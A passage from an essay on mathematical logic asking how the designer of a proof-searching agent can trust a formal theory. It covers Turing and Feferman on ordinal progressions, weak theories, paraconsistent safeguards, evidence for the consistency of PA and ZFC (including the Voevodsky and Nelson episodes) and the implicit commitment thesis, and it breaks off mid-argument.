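Turing asked whether one could solve every problem by continuing the sequence. $T_\omega$ comes after $T_1$, $T_2$ and so on, and contains all their axioms. It cannot prove its own consistency either, so we add Con($T_\omega$) and get $T_{\omega+1}$. The labels are ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, up to ω + ω and beyond. No sequence of ordinals descends forever, and an ordering with this property is called a well-ordering.

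Turing proved that for every true claim of the form "this never happens", some version of $T_{\omega+1}$ proves it. He wrote that this theorem was "of no value", even though it looks like a way around Gödel's theorem. The reason has to do with what counts as a version of $T_{\omega+1}$.

To write Con($T_\omega$) in arithmetic, we need a program that lists the axioms of $T_\omega$, and there are many such programs. Let F be Fermat's last theorem, which states that certain equations have no solutions in positive whole numbers. The following program shows the idea behind Turing's proof in simplified form. It lists the axioms of $T_1$, $T_2$ and so on, but between axioms it tests possible solutions to the equations, and if it finds one, it adds the axiom 0 = 1. Since F is true, this never happens, and the program lists exactly the axioms of $T_\omega$. We then add a new axiom stating that the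 theory listed by this program is consistent. If F were false, the program would add 0 = 1 and the theory would be inconsistent, so the new axiom implies F.

The proof of F uses none of the earlier consistency axioms. We would already have to know F to know that the program lists the right theory. Walsh (2021) writes in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that the construction encodes the truth of the claim in a non-standard description of the theory. No single version works for all claims because, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind proves every true claim of the form "this never happens".

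Turing also conjectured that repeatedly adding the reflection principle, instead of just consistency, would prove every true sentence of arithmetic. In 1962, Feferman showed that this is false for the basic reflection principle but true for uniform reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory*, the stages up to the ordinal $\omega^{\omega^{\omega+1}}$ are enough to prove them all.

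Feferman's original proof is notoriously difficult, but Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a simpler one:

1. For any sentence A of arithmetic, they construct an ordering L, which a program can compute, such that L is a well-ordering exactly if A is true.
2. They show that repeating uniform reflection along L gives a theory that proves induction along L.
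3. Induction along L implies A.

Here too, the result depends on the choice of L. We have reason to trust theories built up along L only if L is a well-ordering, and to know that it is, we have to know that A is true. Pakhomov and colleagues also found how long the orderings have to be. For example, an ordering of length $\omega + 1$ is enough to prove any true claim of the form "on every data file, the learning program eventually settles".

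Turing hoped to measure a theorem's depth by how late in the sequence it appears. This measure is useless if we may choose any description of the stages, because every true "this never happens" claim then appears by stage ω + 1.

The choice of descriptions can also leave some truths unproved. In *Consistency of formal systems*, a posting to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, the logician Torkel Franzén recalls a result of Feferman and Clifford Spector. With some choices, one can repeat uniform reflection through all the ordinals that a program can describe and still fail to prove a true "this never happens" claim. Feferman showed that other choices yield every truth of arithmetic, but as Walsh explains, identifying such a choice is harder than identifying the truths themselves.

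The designer could restrict the agent to natural descriptions of the ordinals, which nobody has rigged to encode an answer. Logicians know many examples, but according to *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024), there is still no general account of what makes a description natural. The agent therefore has no test for telling a natural description from a rigged one. The designer can choose one natural system in advance, but the resulting theory still cannot prove its own consistency.

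### Using a weaker theory

Since extending T only moves the problem to the extended theory, a cautious designer might instead use the weakest theory that suffices. One candidate is elementary function arithmetic, or EA. It can prove that $2^n$ exists for every n, but not that a tower of n 2s exists for every n. Walsh notes that EA is just strong enough to code formulas and proofs in the usual way.

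EA may be enough for most mathematics about finite objects. In 1999, Friedman conjectured that it proves every theorem published in the *Annals of Mathematics* whose statement involves only finite objects. The conjecture is still open. It covers Fermat's last theorem, although Andrew Wiles's published proof uses far more abstract tools. EA cannot prove every true statement about finite objects, and Friedman's statement about trees and Goodstein's theorem are two that it cannot. Such examples are rare, which is why logicians looked for them.

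Reverse mathematics, a research programme Friedman also started, determines which axioms a given theorem needs. These axioms are often weaker than they seem. For example, the theory ACA₀ covers infinite sets of numbers and proves many of the standard theorems of calculus. Yet it proves the same sentences about numbers as PA, as Pakhomov and colleagues mention. An agent could therefore use ACA₀ instead of PA without the designer having to assume anything more about its arithmetic.

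Walsh describes a pattern among the theories that mathematicians actually use, from EA through PA to strong set theories. Given any two of them, the consistency of one seems to imply the consistency of the other. Logicians can construct pairs of theories for which this fails, and nobody has explained the pattern or defined "natural theory" well enough to prove it. If the pattern holds, a designer choosing between two natural theories can hope to establish which one assumes less.

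A weaker theory proves fewer theorems and needs longer proofs. Gödel observed that proofs can be shorter in a stronger theory, so some proofs that fit on a page in PA may be too long for any computer in EA. Suppose the designer is 99.9% confident in a weak theory that finds a proof for half of the agent's tasks, and 99% confident in a strong theory that finds one for all of them. With the payoffs of the register example, the agent earns about 9.5 points per task using the weak theory and 9.8 using the strong one. If the designer's confidence in the strong theory fell to 98.5%, the agent would earn only 4.7 points per task with it.

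The agent can use different theories for different actions. A proof shows which axioms it uses, so the action rule could accept any PA-proof for low-stakes actions and require an EA-proof when a mistake would be very harmful. But if the designer adds strong reflection principles to compensate for the weak theory's limits, the advantage disappears. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed in the 1960s that adding uniform reflection to primitive recursive arithmetic gives PA. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) cites this result and a similar one by Daniel Leivant for theories with less induction than PA.

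### Containing a contradiction

The designer can also accept that T may be inconsistent and limit what a contradiction can prove. A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction does not entail every sentence. Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, for instance, allows a sentence to be both true and false. Suppose A is both, and B is only false. Then "A or B" is true because A is true, and not-A is true because A is false, but B is not true. The last step of the explosion argument therefore fails, so a contradiction about tree sizes no longer yields a proof that writing 3 and 5 achieves the goal.

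The forum post mentioned above proposes an agent that uses a version of PA based on this logic. The agent takes an action if it can prove that the action achieves the goal. One commenter pointed out that the agent would take the action even if it could also prove that the action does not achieve the goal, because its program never checks for this. The commenter suggested also requiring the agent to prove that it is not the case that the action fails.

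The author agreed that the agent needs a condition of this kind. However, in a logic that tolerates contradictions, a proof that the action does not fail doesn't rule out a proof that it does. The commenter suspected that "consistently achieves the goal" would be hard to express in such a logic.

Another commenter asked when, if ever, a proof that an action achieves the goal implies that it really does, and whether this agent is guaranteed to do better than one that uses BAD. Paraconsistent logic alone cannot guarantee this. It can ensure that some sentences have no proof, but the designer needs the provable sentences to be true.

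A simpler safeguard, which also works in classical logic, is for the agent to search for a proof of not-B before it acts on a proof of B. If the proof of B derives a contradiction and then uses explosion, replacing B with not-B in its last lines gives a proof of not-B of almost the same length. The agent will therefore find one if it has time to search all proofs up to slightly more than the length of the proof of B. The check is less reliable when a false axiom leads to B directly, as with the negation of Friedman's statement, where the shortest refutation may be too long to find.

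If the agent finds a contradiction, it can fall back to a weaker theory. PA suits this because it is the union of a sequence of theories, each of which allows induction for more complex formulas than the one before. A proof is finite, so a contradiction in PA would use induction only up to some level of complexity, and the agent could drop the induction axioms at that level and above. It would then have to discard the theorems whose proofs used the dropped axioms, which it can do only if it has kept the proofs.

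The theory below that level may also be inconsistent. PA proves that each theory in the sequence is consistent, but if PA is inconsistent, it proves every statement, so its proofs are not evidence. The designer therefore needs independent grounds for trusting the weaker theory. The fallback also does not help the agent that is waiting for its recovery program, because that agent's theory is consistent and no contradiction will ever appear. When a contradiction does exist, the fallback helps only if the agent finds it before taking an irreversible action.

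## What evidence is there that a theory is consistent?

Designers need independent grounds for trusting any theory they use, whether it is a weak fallback or ZFC. Some philosophers hold that anyone who accepts a theory may also accept, without evidence, that it is consistent. There is also evidence that PA and ZFC are consistent, and it is stronger for PA.

### Theories that failed

The most obvious evidence is that nobody has found a contradiction. Giuseppe Peano published the axioms behind PA in 1889, and ZFC took roughly its present form in the 1920s, so mathematicians have used both for about a century without finding one. Several other theories by leading logicians were found to be inconsistent within a decade.

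| Theory | Proposed | Who found the contradiction | Years it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottlob Frege's logic for arithmetic | 1893 | Bertrand Russell, 1902 | 9 |
| Alonzo Church's logic of functions | 1932 | Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser, 1935 | 3 |
| W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic* | 1940 | Rosser, 1942 | 2 |
| ZFC with a Reinhardt cardinal | 1967 | Kenneth Kunen, 1971 | 4 |
| Per Martin-Löf's first type theory | 1971 | Jean-Yves Girard, by 1972 | about 1 |

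Frege's axioms implied that for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it. Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Church's system, which let a function take any function as its argument, including itself, was also inconsistent. Quine's system and Martin-Löf's, which had a type of all types, both allowed versions of an older paradox about the ordering of all ordinals. William Reinhardt's axiom stated, roughly, that one can map the universe of sets into itself, moving some of the sets, without changing the truth of any statement about them. Kunen refuted it using the axiom of choice, and nobody has refuted it without that axiom.

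So axioms can look right to an expert and still be inconsistent. The table can only list theories whose contradictions somebody found, so it doesn't show that all inconsistent theories fail within ten years, or that PA and ZFC have passed a test by lasting longer. An inconsistent theory whose shortest contradiction is too long to write down would never appear in the table. The number of years also matters less than how hard people looked. Frege's book had few readers, but one of them saw the problem.

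### What a clean record is worth

Let p be the designer's confidence that T is consistent before considering the record, and let d be the chance that someone would have found a contradiction by now if T had one. A consistent T is certain to have a clean record, and an inconsistent T has one with probability 1 − d. By Bayes' theorem, the designer's confidence should now be

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}.$$

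Suppose the designer starts out 90% confident that the theory is consistent. If d is 0.5, the clean record raises this to about 94.7%, and if d is 0.99, to about 99.9%. If d is 0, the designer's confidence stays at 90% no matter how many years pass.

The register agent needs about 98% confidence. Starting from 90%, the designer reaches this only if d is above 82%. If a wrong action lost a million points, d would have to be above 99.98%.

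Philosophers disagree about how large d is for set theory. Paseau (2021) collects their mostly brief remarks in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*. Hartry Field thinks that if the axioms were inconsistent, someone would probably have found a contradiction by now. John Burgess points out that mathematicians have used the axioms in daring ways, and John Mayberry notes that set theorists have looked for contradictions in much stronger systems. Dan Waxman considers the resulting support for consistency fairly weak.

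Mayberry's point matters more for PA than for ZFC. A contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in ZFC and in every stronger set theory, and stronger theories often have much shorter proofs. For example, ZFC has a short proof of Friedman's statement about trees, so adding the statement's negation to ZFC, rather than to PA, gives a contradiction in a few pages. People who work in strong theories therefore also test the weaker ones, and can find faults that nobody working only in the weaker ones could reach.

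### Are short proofs a fair sample?

Con(T) is a general claim about numbers, and each proof that people have written without reaching 0 = 1 confirms one case of it. Mathematicians are wary of claims that rest only on checked cases. In 1919, George Pólya counted the prime factors of each number up to 1,500, including repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. He found that for every n from 2 to 1,500, at least half of the numbers up to n had an odd number of prime factors, and he conjectured that this holds for all larger n. The conjecture first fails at n = 906,150,257.

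In *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, Baker (2007) argued that checked cases give no support to a general claim about numbers. The properties of numbers vary with their size and we can only check small ones, so the sample is biased, and infinitely many numbers always remain unchecked. Baker allowed that mathematicians can have other reasons to believe an unproved claim. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The number of such sums tends to increase as the even numbers get larger, so if the conjecture is false, it probably fails for a small number.

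Sean Walsh and Waxman replied that physicists also make all their observations in one small region, near us in space and time, and we still accept their generalisations. Baker answers that we have no prior reason to think distance from us affects how matter behaves, but we know that size affects the properties of numbers.

Paseau gives a different reply, based on probabilities. Suppose you are 70% confident that a claim holds for all numbers, and learning that it holds for every number small enough to check would raise this to only 70.1%. Then you must already have been 0.7/0.701, or about 99.86%, sure that it holds for those small numbers. Now divide the remaining numbers into blocks of the same size as this first one. If the blocks are independent, the probabilities that the claim holds in each block must multiply to 0.7, so at most 248 of the later blocks can be less certain than the first.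 Checking any of the others would have raised your confidence no more than checking the first. A sceptic can still say that no single block is much evidence about the rest, but it is hard to maintain that small numbers are especially poor evidence.

Baker has since withdrawn his argument. In *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), he still thinks that small numbers are a biased sample, but now holds that the bias helps. A thousand professional athletes are also a biased sample, but they test a supposed limit on human strength better than a random sample would, because they are more likely to exceed it. The numbers up to 1,000 include squares, primes and perfect numbers (which equal the sum of their smaller divisors), as well as the smallest example of almost every property that mathematicians care about. General claims often fail in such cases, which is why Goldbach's conjecture has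 to exclude 2. A claim that holds for all these numbers has therefore passed a severe test, although Baker says only that this gives it some support, and Pólya's conjecture shows that it can still be false.

Baker's argument partly applies to proofs. A short proof can apply a theory's most powerful axioms to the most extreme cases, such as the set of all sets with some property, as Russell did when he refuted Frege. But a theory's shortest proof of a contradiction may still be long, as Friedman's statement shows.

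Proofs also differ in which axioms they use. ZFC's axiom of replacement says that if we replace each member of a set with some object, the results also form a set. Paseau notes that someone who distrusts this axiom will put little weight on a long record of proofs that avoid it. Most ordinary mathematics makes little use of replacement, and most proofs in arithmetic use induction only for fairly simple properties. The record therefore supports the heavily used parts of ZFC and PA better than the theories as a whole. If the agent's proofs use those parts, the designer has more evidence of consistency.

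### The numbers themselves

A more direct argument for PA is that its axioms are true. Each one holds for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and the rules of proof derive only true statements from true statements. Since 0 = 1 is false, PA cannot prove it. A model of a theory is a structure in which all of the theory's axioms hold, and the natural numbers are the intended model of PA.

This argument implies that PA is sound, which is stronger than consistency, so the designer can trust any theorem of arithmetic that PA proves, including a theorem that a search will succeed. The absence of any known contradiction supports only consistency. If PA is consistent, the theory PA + ¬Con(PA) will never yield a contradiction either, even though it is unsound.

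Chow (2018) explains in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that one can carry out the argument for PA's consistency in ZFC, or in much weaker theories, and that it settles the question by ordinary standards. A doubter can attack the assumption that every sentence in the language of PA is meaningful. Such sentences can contain long alternations, such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z there is a w", and there may be no way to compute whether they hold. But one can accept the argument without believing that infinite sets exist. According to Chow, Feferman rejected the existence of infinite sets and still found the argument completely convincing.

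ZFC has an intended model too, but it is harder to grasp. Set theorists picture the sets as built in stages, starting from the empty set, with each stage containing all the sets that can be formed from earlier ones. This picture makes the axioms plausible, but we must understand what "all the sets" means at infinite stages and accept that the stages continue far enough for replacement to hold. Adding an axiom that some stage satisfies all of ZFC's axioms gives a theory that proves Con(ZFC), but only by assuming more than ZFC does.

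### Gentzen's proof

In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen published a proof of PA's consistency that avoids infinite sets. Chow, following the logician William Tait, explains the idea as a game. The board holds a finite number of sentences about numbers, and you win when one of them is a true sentence with no logical words, such as 8 > 7.

On your turn, you choose a sentence from the board. If it is "A or B", you add A or B to the board. If it begins "there is a number", you pick a number and add that case. If it is "A and B" or begins "for every number", your opponent makes the choice instead, and the result replaces the sentence. For example, if the board holds "for every x there is a y such that y > x", your opponent might choose 7 for x. You then choose 8 for y and win.

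You have a winning strategy exactly when at least one of the sentences is true. However, one can describe the strategies without mentioning truth, so the proof also speaks to people who doubt that complex sentences are true or false. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Every axiom of PA has a winning strategy.
2. Given winning strategies for the sentences a rule of proof starts from, one can construct a winning strategy for the sentence it leads to.
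3. So every theorem of PA has a winning strategy.
4. The sentence 0 = 1 has none, because it is false and leaves you no move.
5. So PA does not prove 0 = 1.

The difficulty is in step 2, where Gentzen has to show that play under the new strategy always ends. He tracks the game with ordinals that get smaller as it proceeds. They all lie below ε₀, the first ordinal after ω, $\omega^\omega$, $\omega^{\omega^\omega}$ and so on.

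Chow writes these ordinals as nested lists, which a program can handle. The empty list `[]` is 0, `[[]]` is 1, `[[],[]]` is 2 and `[[[]]]` is ω. We compare lists the way a dictionary orders words, by the first place where they differ. In a dictionary, one can move towards the front forever, as in b, ab, aab, aaab and so on. Chow prevents this by requiring that the items in a list never increase from left to right, which rules out the equivalent of "ab".

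Gentzen's assumption, in Chow's version, is that if a program keeps printing such ordinals and they never increase, they eventually stop changing. The rest of the proof needs only primitive recursive arithmetic, which most logicians regard as very safe. The assumption also implies that PA is 1-consistent.

Two facts bear on whether the assumption is any safer than PA. First, PA almost proves it. If we limit how deeply the lists are nested, PA can prove the claim for each limit, but not for all limits at once. Second, Gentzen's theory includes this assumption but lacks PA's induction for arbitrarily complex formulas, so neither theory contains the other. A theory can therefore prove PA consistent without containing all of PA, contrary to a common belief.

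But if Gentzen's theory is consistent, then so is PA, since a consistent theory of this kind proves no false claim of the form "this never happens". The designer therefore cannot be more confident that Gentzen's theory is consistent than that PA is. The proof raises the designer's confidence in PA only if the claim about lists seems more certain than PA seemed before. It may well, because the claim is a single statement that the designer can examine by itself, whereas PA has infinitely many induction axioms.

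Opinions differ on how convincing Gentzen's reasoning is. *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021) quotes Nicolas Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mainly French mathematicians. Bourbaki found the reasoning less certain than the finite methods Hilbert had wanted, and called its value "essentially a matter of personal psychology for each mathematician". According to the same work, Gaisi Takeuti's conjecture and its solution provided a proof of this type for the theory of real numbers, and Toshiyasu Arai provided one for a substantial part of ZFC. Nobody has one for the whole of ZFC, and the ordinals become much harder to understand as the theories get stronger.

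### If one theory is consistent, so is another

A relative consistency proof shows that if one theory is consistent, then so is a second. It usually gives a method for turning any contradiction in the second theory into a contradiction in the first.

Heyting arithmetic has the same axioms as PA but lacks the law of excluded middle, "A or not-A". Gödel and Gentzen independently found a translation of PA into Heyting arithmetic that replaces "A or B" with "it is not the case that both not-A and not-B", and treats "there is" similarly. The translation would turn any PA-proof of 0 = 1 into a proof of 0 = 1 in Heyting arithmetic. So if PA is inconsistent, Heyting arithmetic is too, and dropping the law of excluded middle would not remove the inconsistency.

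Gödel did something similar for the axiom of choice in 1938. Working in ZF, which is ZFC without that axiom, he defined a restricted collection of sets and proved that every axiom of ZFC holds when we consider only those sets. A contradiction in ZFC would therefore give one in ZF, so a designer who already relies on ZF takes no extra risk of inconsistency by adding choice alone. But choice can conflict with other axioms, as Kunen showed when he used it to refute Reinhardt's axiom.

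Friedman has a relative consistency proof for people who think formal theories like PA are stronger than ordinary mathematics requires. According to Chow, Friedman announced that if PA is inconsistent, then so is a weak base theory combined with one standard fact from analysis that mathematicians use all the time, a version of the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem. In this version, every infinite sequence of fractions within fixed bounds has an infinite subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together.

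A relative consistency proof cannot justify confidence in the theory it starts from. If the designer is 99% sure that ZF is consistent, Gödel's result allows them to be equally sure of ZFC, but it cannot justify the 99%. It also means that if ZFC is inconsistent, so is ZF, so keeping ZF as a backup would be useless.

### Judging axioms by their consequences

In a 1947 essay on the continuum problem, Gödel suggested that we can judge axioms partly by their results, as we judge theories in physics. If a new axiom greatly shortens the proofs of many facts we could already prove, and lets us solve problems that other methods had not solved, we may have reason to accept it even if it is not obvious.

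Penelope Maddy developed this idea in *Believing the Axioms* (1988), which surveys the reasons set theorists give for their axioms. She distinguishes intrinsic reasons, such as when an axiom seems to follow from what we mean by a set, from extrinsic reasons, which concern the axiom's consequences. Both kinds helped ZFC gain acceptance. When critics attacked the axiom of choice, Ernst Zermelo argued that it was self-evident and also listed theorems that mathematicians could not prove without it.

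We can test some of T's consequences directly. If T proves that a search will succeed, we can run it, and if T proves that a search will fail, we can run it for a while and see whether it finds anything. Chow's example is a program that looks for positive whole numbers a and b such that a² = 2b². Mathematicians predict from a proof that it will never find any. He imagines a strict formalist, who thinks mathematical symbols have no meaning and so can only observe that such predictions keep coming true. Chow calls this the unreasonable soundness of mathematics. The obvious explanation is that the theories are sound, at least for claims like these.

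Successful searches give the designer evidence of 1-consistency, which the absence of contradictions alone does not. But a search that has found nothing after a year doesn't refute 1-consistency, because it may just need longer.

Good results are also weaker evidence for consistency than they appear, because an inconsistent theory proves every truth, and its users may never reach a contradiction. Frege derived arithmetic from inconsistent axioms, but later logicians found that most of his derivation needs only one consequence of the inconsistent axiom, and that this consequence does not lead to a contradiction by itself. Human mathematicians also discard strange conclusions and look for the mistake. An agent that searches for proofs of the most attractive conclusions would pursue strange ones instead of discarding them, so it may find contradictions that a century of careful human use has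 missed.

### Two mathematicians who doubted PA

The Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky gave the lecture *What if Current Foundations of Mathematics are Inconsistent?* at the Institute for Advanced Study on 25 September 2010. He said he seriously suspected that someone would one day find a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA).

Part of Voevodsky's case rested on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Tennant (2011), in *comment on the video of the lecture by Voevodsky at IAS*, quoted his slide, which stated that it is impossible to prove the consistency of any system at least as strong as arithmetic. Tennant objected that Gödel had shown only that such a system, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. In the same discussion, Ostrum (2011) quoted another critic, Curtis Franks, who thought Voevodsky could conclude at most that Peano arithmetic might, for all we know, be inconsistent,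 but had heard him repeatedly suggest that it probably is.

Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that PA is inconsistent. PA can prove Con(PA) only if PA is inconsistent, so if it is consistent, we would expect nobody to have found such a proof.

Voevodsky also rejected the two standard consistency proofs. He objected to the argument from the intended model because some properties of numbers are not computable, so we could not always settle a disputed case by checking. He objected that Gentzen's proof relies on a claim about ordinals whose only support is that it seems self-evident. Chow replies that Gentzen argued for the claim by induction, in a way that is not unusual by mathematical standards. Rejecting all reasoning about things we cannot compute would mean giving up the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem and much other mathematics.

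When Friedman asked him to explain himself, Voevodsky answered that the inconsistency of PA was an open and interesting problem, but its consistency was not, since Gödel had shown that nobody can prove it. *But WHAT is an open problem in mathematics?* (2011), a blog post that reproduces the reply, suggests that he counted only a proof within PA itself, a standard by which no proof could ever help show that PA is consistent.

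Edward Nelson of Princeton went further and claimed to have a proof that PA is inconsistent. Baez (2011), in *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic*, reported the claim on 27 September and called it a long shot. Nelson believed he could derive a contradiction even in a small part of primitive recursive arithmetic, which would have undermined Gentzen's proof as well as PA.

His argument used the complexity of a number, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Gregory Chaitin had shown that every consistent theory has a limit ℓ such that it never proves that any particular number has complexity greater than ℓ. This is because a fairly short program could search the theory's proofs for the first one that establishes such a claim, and print the number. If the search succeeded, the program would have printed a number that, according to the proof, no program that short can print.

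Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz had used this result in a new proof of Gödel's second theorem. Consider a finite range of numbers, large enough that at least one has complexity above ℓ. If exactly one does, the theory can find short programs for all the others and so prove that the remaining number's complexity exceeds ℓ. A consistent theory cannot prove this, so at least two numbers must have complexity above ℓ. The same reasoning shows that at least three must, and so on, until every number in the range has complexity above ℓ, which is false. A theory that can prove its own consistency can carry out all these steps, and so reaches a contradiction.

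An ordinary theory cannot prove its own consistency, but it can sometimes prove that a part of itself restricted to proofs of limited complexity is consistent. Nelson therefore tried to use only such proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao doubted this approach based on the published outline. On 28 September, Nelson (2011), in *inconsistency of P*, quoted a message in which Tao traced the problem to how Chaitin's limit depends on the restrictions.

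Three days later, Nelson accepted that Tao and, independently, Daniel Tausk had found an error he could not repair. A simple proof does exist that the remaining number has complexity above ℓ. But Chaitin's program stops at the first proof it finds, which may be a shorter one that uses much more complex formulas, outside the part of the theory that Nelson could show to be consistent. He withdrew his claim and added that the consistency of PA remained an open problem.

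The episode slightly strengthens the case for PA, because a capable mathematician looked hard for a contradiction and failed. But Nelson was pursuing one clever argument, not searching through proofs in general, so his failure does not rule out other kinds of contradiction. While his claim was still in the news, a commenter in the forum thread *Edward Nelson claims proof of inconsistency in Peano Arithmetic* guessed that PA was consistent with probability 99.5% and ZF with probability 99%. Moving from 90% to 99.5% for PA requires about a 95.5% chance that someone would have found a contradiction by now if PA were inconsistent. Either guess would be high enough for the register agent, but both are well below the 99.998% that the designer needs if a mistake loses a million points.

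## Is accepting a theory already a reason to accept its consistency?

The evidence for PA may not make a designer confident enough when mistakes could do serious harm. Some philosophers think there is another source of support, because anyone who accepts PA's axioms is already committed to its consistency, whether or not they have looked for contradictions.

Walter Dean doubts what he calls the implicit commitment thesis. In his 2015 formulation, anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory T is thereby committed to further statements in T's language that are independent of those axioms. The usual examples are Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, and the reflection principle, "if T proves A, then A".

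Accepting a theory is plausibly already a reason to accept its consistency. It would be odd for a mathematician to be certain of every axiom of PA and every rule of logic, but have no opinion on whether they lead to 0 = 1. A contradiction would show that at least one of her axioms is false, so she can't be certain of them all and also leave the question open.

But "committed" can mean at least three things:

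- She is bound to accept Con(PA), and would be irrational if she did not.
- She is permitted to accept it without giving an argument.
- She is justified in accepting it, because her reasons for the axioms are also reasons for Con(PA).

Being bound to believe something is different from being justified in believing it, and either can occur without the other. Someone who believes for no good reason that every sentence in a certain book is true is bound to believe that the book doesn't contradict itself, but isn't justified in believing it. And we may reasonably rely on a watch without testing it, but we aren't bound to, since it isn't irrational to test it first.

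The obvious way to justify Con(PA) is to appeal to the truth of PA's axioms. Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) points out that this does not show that accepting PA implicitly commits one to Con(PA). The argument uses principles about truth that PA lacks, and PA together with those principles proves Con(PA). Brauer and others have therefore looked for a way to justify Con(PA) without a theory of truth.

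### Trust without an argument

One route starts from Crispin Wright's work on scepticism. Wright calls a question together with a procedure for answering it a cognitive project. For example, asking what time it is and looking at your watch to find out is a cognitive project, which presupposes that the watch works. According to Wright, we are entitled to rely on a presupposition without justifying it if we have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure.

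Wright's main example is the belief that there is an external world. You might argue that you seem to see your hands, so you have hands, so there is an external world. But seeming to see hands is a reason to think you have them only if you already rely on there being an external world. Wright concludes that we may trust that there is one, but that this does not give us a right to believe it.

Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, applies this to PA and argues that here we can earn a right to believe as well as to trust. He imagines a mathematician who justifiably believes the axioms of PA, and no other mathematics, and has never asked whether PA is consistent. She reflects in three stages:

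1. She notices what she accepts. She believes the basic axioms, and she would accept any instance of the induction scheme, whatever formula it contained. She concludes, by induction, that she is disposed to believe whatever PA proves.
2. She realises that if she derived a contradiction in PA, her commitment to it would collapse. She can now either weaken that commitment or come to believe that PA is consistent. If she is rational and keeps her full commitment, she forms the belief.
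3. She codes proofs as numbers, as Gödel did, and shows that an arithmetical formula expresses provability in PA. Her belief that PA is consistent becomes a belief in the arithmetical sentence Con(PA).

The third stage requires the ordinary provability formula, not a variant like Rosser's.

She does not justify the step in stage 2 where she starts to believe that PA is consistent. Horsten holds that she doesn't need to, because she is entitled to make explicit what she was already relying on. If she already knew the axioms, she now knows Con(PA) too. He quotes the philosopher Tyler Burge, who thinks we know that arithmetic is consistent although "no proof of it adds significantly to the ground for our belief".

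Horsten is defending a permission here, not an obligation. Solomon Feferman had described reflection as finding out what one ought to accept, given that one accepts a theory. Horsten rejects this stronger claim because the mathematician can rationally take the other option in stage 2 and keep using PA only until a contradiction turns up. He knows mathematicians who are not sure that ZFC is consistent. They can become less confident in its axioms without any visible change in their work.

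The entitlement also depends on the initial trust being reasonable. Suppose you believe whatever a guru teaches simply because you assume he is holy. You then notice that you rely on him, and come to believe that he is reliable. You have made your trust explicit just as the mathematician did, but in Horsten's view you are not entitled to the new belief.

The argument therefore won't persuade anyone with serious doubts about PA. Whether the mathematician is entitled to believe Con(PA) depends on whether she was justified in believing the axioms, which is what the doubter questions. It is also unclear whether PA meets Wright's second condition. If Gentzen's assumption about nested lists is more secure than PA, we can use it to justify Con(PA), so our position is not one of entitlement.

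### From certainty to reflection

Brauer wants to establish justification, which most philosophers consider stronger than entitlement. He doesn't think our need to rely on a theory is evidence for its consistency. Even an inconsistent theory might serve us perfectly well if its shortest contradiction is too long to write down.

His argument covers theories of which we are mathematically certain, meaning that we have no mathematical grounds to doubt them. Philosophical doubts about whether numbers exist don't count. His example is Robinson arithmetic, whose axioms state only the simplest facts about numbers. He also requires that we grasp the theory through a description of its axioms that we recognise as listing statements we accept.

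If you are certain of T's axioms, you can't have mathematical grounds to doubt "if T proves A, then A". If you had such grounds, there would be a plausible scenario in which T proves A but A is false. A proof can't lead from true axioms to a false conclusion, so at least one axiom would be false in that scenario, and you would have grounds to doubt that axiom too.

This argument assumes that certainty carries over from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". It also assumes it is certain that if the axioms hold, then anything they prove holds. Brauer takes this second premise to be obvious, but it goes beyond what the theory can prove. For example, EA has finitely many axioms, so one sentence can state that they all hold. If EA could prove "if these axioms hold and EA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove Con(EA), which it can't do if it is consistent. The second premise may well be certain,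 but it has to be added to T, as the principles about truth were.

The argument implies that we cannot be certain that a program lists exactly the sentences we can be mathematically certain of. If we were, we could also be certain that the list is consistent. But by Gödel's theorem, its consistency would not follow from the list, so the list would be missing a sentence we can be certain of.

Brauer doubts that the argument extends to theories that are less than certain. If justification always carries over from axioms to theorems, nobody can be justified in believing an inconsistent theory, because it proves 0 = 1 and nobody can be justified in believing that. By this standard, Frege was never justified in believing his axioms, however good his reasons seemed before Russell showed that they were inconsistent. A designer who adopted the standard would have to know that a theory was consistent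 before knowing whether they were justified in believing it.

### Rules for believing and for being committed

Cezary Cieśliński takes a different approach, adding a predicate for "rationally believable" much as Weaver added one for "assertible". One of his axioms is that whatever the theory proves is believable. Horsten explains that if the starting theory includes a suitably weak theory of truth, the extended theory proves that the reflection principles are believable. The reasoner may then accept them outright, unless there is an overriding reason not to. *Reflecting on believability* (2024) compares this approach with its main competitors and argues that the formal results favour it.

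The step from "this is believable" to belief is not a proof. A person can judge what counts as an overriding reason, but a designer would have to define the term before a machine could follow the rule.

Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai instead ask what conditions a person's commitments must satisfy. They proposed two axioms in 2022, and *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* restates them, slightly weakening one. Let I(T) be the collection of statements that someone who accepts T is committed to.

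- Invariance: suppose a fast program can turn any T-proof into a U-proof of the same sentence, and a very weak arithmetic proves this. Then I(U) contains everything in I(T).
- Generalisation (their name for it is Reflection): if the weak arithmetic proves that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then I(T) contains "for every n, A(n)".

Both sound modest, but together they imply that anyone who accepts T is committed to uniform reflection for T. The proof goes as follows:

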